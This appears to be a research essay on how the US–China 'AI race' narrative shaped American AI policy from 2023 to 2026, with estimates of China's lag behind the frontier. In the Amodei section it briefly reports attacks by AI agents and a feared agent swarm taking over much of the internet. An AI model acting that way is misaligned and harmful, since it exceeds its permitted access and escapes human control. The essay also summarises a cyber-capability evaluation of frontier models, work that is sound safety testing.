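Chip sales mattered far more in his account. He cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much with it. Selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two to one. Yet David Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of the race, supported such sales. Sacks could defend both positions because he defined winning as market share, but people who oppose safety rules because China might reach AGI first can't use that defense.

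The weakest part of the estimate is the price of the training run. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing would already be 2.5 percent of that. A rule that held up a model for a month would also set the company back a month, however many chips it owned. The figure covers only the cost of disclosure and testing, not that of an agreed slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that safety rules might increase the American lead. California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, makes companies explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that let governments locate chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander also thought that visible American caution might strengthen people in China who want more caution there. A little evidence suggests that American talk of a race can weaken them. Samm Sacks of New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House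 published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They criticized an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. They said the pause should be verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose one if the companies didn't act quickly.

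Eric Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China". At a Senate hearing that April, Mike Rounds of South Dakota said the greater risk was to pause while competitors leapt ahead. Jason Matheny, by then the head of RAND, objected at the same hearing that an international pause would be extremely hard to verify.

Matheny's point was the stronger one in 2023. No Chinese developer had a model as good as GPT-4, so Chinese companies would have spent the six months trying to reach the level where the Americans had stopped. They could have gone past it in secret, but only after closing a large gap.

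The pause would probably have failed even without the China argument. No leading company agreed to stop, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competitor, xAI, that summer. Each company would have had to trust the others to stop, which is the problem Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described for teams A and B.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for the ability to cause severe harm and keep a way of shutting them down. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the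 greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not.

By Alexander's figures, the bill's direct costs were too small to decide a race. Its opponents had a stronger argument about openly released models: if the threat of lawsuits stopped Meta from publishing its models, developers around the world might build on Chinese ones instead. This was speculative in 2024, but it described how a modest rule could have a large effect.

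Western developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic obtained changes and then thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models. China was not among his main reasons, so the China argument may have helped mobilise opponents without deciding the outcome.

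### Blocking state laws

From 2025, companies and the Trump administration took the argument to Washington, where they tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump returned to office. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

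In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Transformer reported that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

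The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many state officials from both parties had opposed it because they wanted to keep their power to protect children and consumers. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". By then Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

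Companies can reasonably complain about having to follow fifty different sets of rules, but the complaint would be just as reasonable if China had no AI industry. Competition with China strengthens it only if the rules slow the United States down significantly. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes between laws for the many organisations that use AI and laws for the few companies that develop it. A Colorado law of 2024 would have required schools, hospitals and employers that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination and to offer appeals. Such a law affects thousands of organisations and could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is where Alexander thinks China is most likely to win. A safety law for a few very rich developers would slow that spread much less. People who worry about China would have reason to fight the first kind of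 law harder than the second, but the House ban on state AI laws covered both.

### The postponed executive order of May 2026

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was itself considering some federal oversight. In May Trump postponed an executive order on frontier models, and the US lead over China was again part of the case against the order.

Then, in early June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a sharp change of course. The reviews are voluntary. National security agencies may get early access to the models best at hacking, but they cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

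Thirty days is a large part of a two- or three-month lead, so the objection deserved more attention than it would have in 2023. But a company can keep training its next model and using the current one internally while officials test it, so the review delays sales more than research. It therefore hurts the United States somewhat in a contest for market share and much less in a race to AGI.

### Amodei's plan and Trump's answer

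On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Two years earlier he had wanted democracies to develop AI quickly and keep it from their rivals. He now gave two reasons for more caution: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

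Amodei proposed three steps, none of which required anyone to stop training models. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevented this. Third, democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could verify it.

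Amodei accepted most of the China argument and built his plan around it. Under the plan's rule, as Bauschard describes it, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. In terms of the 2013 model, he wanted to push C further back so that A and B could take more safety precautions.

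Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. Under his own rule, a lead of two or three months is far too short for that, unless chip controls widen it considerably or China slows down as well.

His way of widening the lead also makes Chinese cooperation less likely. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay and that state media called the slowdown an American strategy of containment. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

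Some Chinese developers feel the same pressure as Western ones. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post on 13 September that AI would soon match him at his own speciality. He said other companies would end his career even if he held back, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post spread widely in China, but it is only one researcher's view. His reasoning fits the model's account of a follower who fears the leader's victory.

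In the United States, Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Critics asked what Anthropic stood to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that competition made the dangers worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China, and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He soon called the campaign a "sick conspiracy", as CNA reported in *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the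 House, also wanted "some safety measures", but not if they meant losing the American edge over China. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), in UnHerd, sided with Trump.

Amodei had proposed a slowdown limited by the lead that Trump wanted to keep. Trump's answer would have been a good reply to a plan for stopping unilaterally. A better objection to Amodei's proposal is that nobody can measure the lead to within a month or two, so a country that tried to use up exactly its advantage could easily slow down for too long.

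On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The main Western developers had reached an agreement on safety, but it relied on them to police themselves, and Trump wanted them to press ahead. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord "a start". According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Congress seemed unlikely to go further before a major accident.

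In November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also welcomed a small step by Washington and Beijing, which had agreed during Xi Jinping's visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

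## Chinese models near the frontier, and whether the race talk helped cause it

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, a model only a few months behind the best American ones. No Chinese developer had clearly come so close before. The release came nine years after Robert Work spoke about Chinese investment in AI and seven years after Eric Schmidt gave his three dates. Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier since then, but none has taken the overall lead.

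### DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced such models in September 2024 but did not explain how it trained them. DeepSeek gave its model many maths and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. It then published the method and let anyone download the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives R1 a score of 139 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months before R1, has a score of 137, and the full o1, released five weeks before R1, has 143. The margins of error overlap slightly, but R1 was probably better than o1-mini and worse than o1.

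A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, said people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The comparison fitted better than it had in 2017, because China now had a strong model as well as a plan. But the Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, whereas DeepSeek had quickly matched something OpenAI had already done.

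### Three ways to measure the gap

The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index compares the two countries' best models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the American lead shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On HumanEval, a coding test, it shrank from 31.6 points to 3.7. These figures exaggerate China's progress because the tests had become too easy. Once the leading model answers about nine questions in ten correctly, it has little room to improve, and a weaker model can match its score.

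The AI Index also uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The top American model's rating was 9.3 percent above the top Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7 percent above it in February 2025. Ratings were near 1,400, so the 1.7 percent gap was about 24 points, which means people would choose the American answer about 53 percent of the time. That is nearly a tie, but the ratings measure what people like, and they may prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one.

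Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can still distinguish models when easier ones no longer do. It finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The lag did not shrink steadily, and the gap grew from about three points when R1 came out to about nine at the end of 2025. Chinese developers released models scoring about 145 in July, September, November and December of that year. Over the same months, American developers' scores rose from 147, for xAI's Grok 4, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

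The third method comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the test results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

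The gap varied widely by subject. On one set of maths problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On hacking puzzles, they scored 32 and 71 percent. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose had suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI isn't neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But Epoch AI, which has no such task, found a similar average lag for earlier models.

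### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to lead the Frontend Code Arena, came out on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text answers, and cost 40 percent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more cautious, writing on his blog Interconnects that he thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

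Even Moonshot's own figures don't support the claim in Fedasiuk's title. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins for K3 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. K3 was a strong model, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial Epoch score put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

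Kimi K3's weakest known results are in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which the American models did about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and hacking is only one skill. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already be dangerous to a poorly defended network.

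The British institute, a government body that tests AI models, had earlier compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The Decoder reports that it estimated open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI's own comparison gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

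Epoch puts the open models eight points behind, close to the nine-point gap between China and the United States at the end of 2025. At the frontier's pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, a nine-point gain took seven to eight months. In 2026, American developers gained eight points in about four months. If the two scales are comparable, the lag fell to about four months mainly because American progress sped up, while the difference in capability hardly changed.

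Estimates from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether China is catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reported a June figure of 6 percent from Bloomberg Intelligence. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. Neither percentage can be converted into months, because a few percent can mean a lot on a hard test and nothing on an easy one. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. He blamed export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers.

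| Estimate | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| British institute, in The Decoder, by mid-2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | One researcher's judgement of Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
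| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible lag under tighter restrictions | Up to 9 months |

Most of these estimates are between four and eight months, so the Asia Society's figure of two to three months is at the low end. An agreed slowdown would have somewhat more room than that figure implies.

China also has many strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba with its Qwen models, and Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking before K3. If one fails or loses its chips, another can take its place.

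### Fewer chips, good models

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in model performance. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. xAI probably used almost 90 times as much computing power for Grok 3, released a month after R1, as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two models have nearly the same score. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, also seems to have needed less computing power than GPT-4, though that estimate is speculative.

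DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it understates what a newcomer would have to pay. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. Many clusters are secret, so the true ratio is uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". He was defending the administration's chip policy, but independent estimates of Huawei's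 output also show a long lag.

### Scoring Schmidt's forecasts

Schmidt took his dates of 2020 and 2025 from Beijing's plan, but they can still be scored as forecasts.

| Forecast | Highly cited papers | Chips | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught up by 2020 | Right for the top 5 and 10 percent | Wrong | Wrong: no Chinese equal to GPT-3 |
| Better by 2025 | Right for the top 1 percent, though not for the 100 most cited in 2022 | Wrong | Wrong: about seven months behind on average |

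Schmidt himself later gave evidence against the first date. He told ABC News in December 2024 that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the previous six months. By that account, China was still behind in early 2024.

His answer to a question at the 2017 conference was a better forecast. He expected the American lead to last five years, and in November 2022 the US still led in both chips and language models. He also thought China might have roughly caught up by then, which it had in research papers but not in models.

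Schmidt was right to warn that China would be a strong rival by the mid-2020s, but wrong that it would be ahead overall by 2025. China did meet the more modest target in its own plan, which was for "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by that year. Its best open models in 2025 scored well above gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI released that August.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

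China's main AI policies are about using the technology. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, targets more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and he also spoke of unprecedented risks.

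The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools and basic software. AGI is not on the list, and neither the AI+ Initiative nor the final plan of March 2026 commits Beijing to building it.

The Chinese state does spend heavily on AI. Bank of America's analysts expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, more than half of it from the government. A national AI fund began in January 2025 with about $8 billion. Much of this money goes to data centres, power and industrial uses, and a government could later use those data centres to train an AGI. But American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI, according to DW (2026), and Beijing has not tried to match them.

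The Chinese government still shows no sign of pooling the country's scarce chips, which dozens of developers compete for, and nobody has published evidence of a secret state project.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money, and that China could not follow others forever. Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, set out to teach machines to think like humans. Their funding has grown since the early comparisons with OpenAI, and by July 2026 DeepSeek had raised billions, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

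Most likely, some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, while the government is trying to spread AI through the economy and end the country's reliance on foreign chips. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Schmidt and Selina Xu also argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use.

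Beijing's priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that AGI was near and would decide the balance of power.

### How talk of a race could produce one

Arbel and Tokson describe a self-fulfilling loop. It would start with American leaders who believe China is racing, so they spend more on AI and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders couldn't be sure these moves were defensive, partly because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Beijing would then put more money into chips and models, Americans would cite that as proof of the race, and anyone in either country who wanted to slow down would have to explain why the other side would do the same.

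Liu and Widder found part of this loop in commentary on DeepSeek, which had trained R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. A US House committee treated the result as evidence that the controls had gaps. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said it showed that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate. Each interpretation supported doing more of what that government was already doing.

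The scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races between the world wars with equations in which each country's effort depends partly on its own aims and partly on its rival's effort. A simple version with invented numbers shows what exaggeration can do. Let *A* be the American effort and *C* the Chinese one:

*A* = 10 + 0.5 × *C*

*C* = 5 + 0.5 × *A*

The two efforts settle at about 16.7 for the United States and 13.3 for China. If Americans believe China's effort is twice what it really is, the first equation becomes *A* = 10 + *C*, and the efforts rise to 30 and 20. The exaggerated belief raises China's real effort by half, which makes the belief partly true.

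But China's effort would also be 13.3 if China had greater ambitions of its own and didn't respond to the United States at all. American exaggeration would then change nothing in China. The effort is the same size under both explanations, so we need evidence about timing and motives to tell them apart.

### Where China did respond

The best evidence of a Chinese response concerns chips. China's national semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. In May 2024, nineteen months after the October 2022 controls, it raised 344 billion, slightly more than in the first two rounds combined. Together with the party's "extraordinary measures" and official pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, this makes it hard to believe that the controls had no effect on Beijing's plans.

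This is evidence about export controls, though, and only indirectly about race talk. A ban on chips hurts Chinese companies in a way that a speech in Washington about winning a race does not. If the talk pushed China towards self-reliance, it probably did so by helping to bring about the controls.

The controls also gave Beijing a stronger reason to compete, but they left Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, which may have kept their models further from the frontier. Liang's complaint about the embargo suggests that DeepSeek would have had better models sooner without it.

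The evidence that American rhetoric weakened Chinese advocates of safety is thin, since it rests mainly on the one remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai. The speaker was in a position to know, but safety work in China did not stop. In December 2024, after years of race talk, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025, the month of Sacks's meeting, the Chinese premier proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. These measures may be weak. They might have been stronger in a friendlier climate, but nobody has shown that.

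### What else explains China's progress

China wanted its own advanced technology long before Americans spoke of an AI race. Its 2006 national science plan called for "indigenous innovation", and its semiconductor fund began in 2014, a year before Work's speech on Chinese AI. Made in China 2025 aimed to make 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Beijing would have spent a great deal on chips and AI even without the race talk, though perhaps less than it did.

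Private ambition explains more about the models. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang ran before DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, before the October 2022 controls and before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT proved popular, companies across China started to build similar products. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after researching language models at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. These people would have had commercial and scientific reasons to build better models even if no American official had ever mentioned a race.

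Chinese developers also had a lot of public work to learn from. Google published the transformer design in 2017, Meta released its models openly, and Chinese developers now publish many of their own methods. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy abilities of its Claude models. The Decoder sees K3's weak hacking results as some support for the charge of distillation, but a company that had paid less attention to hacking would have got similar results.

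Race talk was probably a minor cause of Chinese models getting near the frontier. Open research, the example of ChatGPT and the plans of a few founders explain most of it. Race talk more plausibly helped cause China's drive to make its own chips, by contributing to the US export controls that spurred it. That drive has so far done little for the models, most of which depended on Nvidia chips, but it could matter much more when Huawei's chips improve.

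It may also have changed how people in both countries think about stopping. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a post about a "cruel arms race" the day after Dario Amodei called for democracies to keep their lead over China. That is at least consistent with the loop, although Liu was mostly worried about his own career.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. They agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI between the two governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They set up a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents in Washington in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), both sides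 also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that the governments did not define an incident or specify what one side would have to tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

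They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second promise is narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose a minor target by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

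The competition continued anyway. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He had a point, because rivals can agree on limits that serve them both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. An incident channel could also ease the security dilemma by letting each side ask about an alarming event before reacting.

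### How Beijing talks about the race

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Chen (2026) quotes him in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. The article also quotes a Fudan University scholar who thought the effort to contain China was pushing safety aside in Washington.

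The state magazine Beijing Review published a more careful version of this view. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and that both countries will keep competing. He argues that race talk becomes dangerous when each side assumes the other would exploit any restraint, because speeding up then seems reasonable to both. He also describes the September summit differently from the White House. He says the two presidents agreed to use each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other", and he refers throughout to AI, never to super intelligence.

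Chinese state media are less careful when China is doing well. Xinhua called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States, which was not true on any broad measure. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. Two weeks after the summit, China Daily announced that the gap between the two countries was the smallest on record.

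## Did the framing shape US policy before the evidence was in?

The race framing probably made the October 2022 chip controls broader, at a time when there was little sign that China was close to the United States in general AI. It mattered less when Congress created the security commission in 2018, and it probably was not decisive in Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. Some critics see a much larger influence, while defenders of the controls say officials had to act before China caught up.

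### Who promoted the race, and who gained

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has made the fullest case that the race was mostly an American story. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave accepted that talk of a race partly reflected China's announced goals. His chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published in a 2026 book, compares American claims about the race with Chinese policy and finds important differences. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

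This claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny that the two countries compete in AI. He even thinks it plausible that a leader in AI could one day keep its advantage indefinitely, according to an extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. But he argues that Beijing isn't racing to gain such a lead. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI but that it is "being run between U.S. companies", which use China to justify it. They say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, and the country's leaders want AI mainly to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports.

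In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on who spread the story. Liu's article in Transformer, which is largely based on the paper, compares what companies said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with the policies, contracts and appointments that followed.

Liu describes two groups of promoters with different aims. Under Biden, Eric Schmidt's policy group, Georgetown's CSET, RAND and Anthropic's Dario Amodei helped make the case for keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, influence passed to investors and companies that wanted more exports and fewer rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to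 Trump's inauguration fund. The day after attending the ceremony, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did the same in their 2025 suggestions for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

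Liu's examples are good evidence that companies used the race argument and often benefited from the policies they asked for. They are weaker evidence that the argument changed policy too early, because most date from 2023 or later, when Chinese developers were catching up. For instance, Transformer credits Palantir with up to $10 billion in contracts, but that figure is the ceiling of an August 2025 Army agreement that combined 75 existing contracts and came half a year after DeepSeek's R1. Facebook and Palantir cited China in 2018 and 2019, but the warnings that officials acted on came mostly from Pentagon planners, commissioners and policy researchers, some of whom, including Schmidt, also had business interests.

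Industry influence is an especially poor explanation for the chip controls. Nvidia lost sales because of them and called them "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a political consensus that put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals. Axios reporters quoted by Liu found the same attitude among Biden's senior staff and said that every background conversation with them "came back to China".

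### Security language and racial imagery

He and Heeks explain this attitude as securitisation. They reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with policy documents from major agencies, commissions and think tanks. Writers who accepted the phrase argued, among other things, that AI is harder to contain than a missile. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, expressed a strong version of this thinking in an order on military AI quoted by Arbel and Tokson, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

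A review of this kind shows how people argue, but it can't show that a law would have failed without the argument. A search for "AI cold war" is also likely to find many writers who object to the phrase. He and Heeks cite a 2022 study arguing that Beijing also presents AI as a security matter, to win support from local governments, companies and the public.

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, offers a reason why weak evidence may have been enough to shape policy. She argues that the arms-race story treats East and West as opposed civilisations and revives old European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. According to He and Heeks, she also sees parallels with American alarm about Japanese technology in the 1980s, when violence against Asian Americans was rising.

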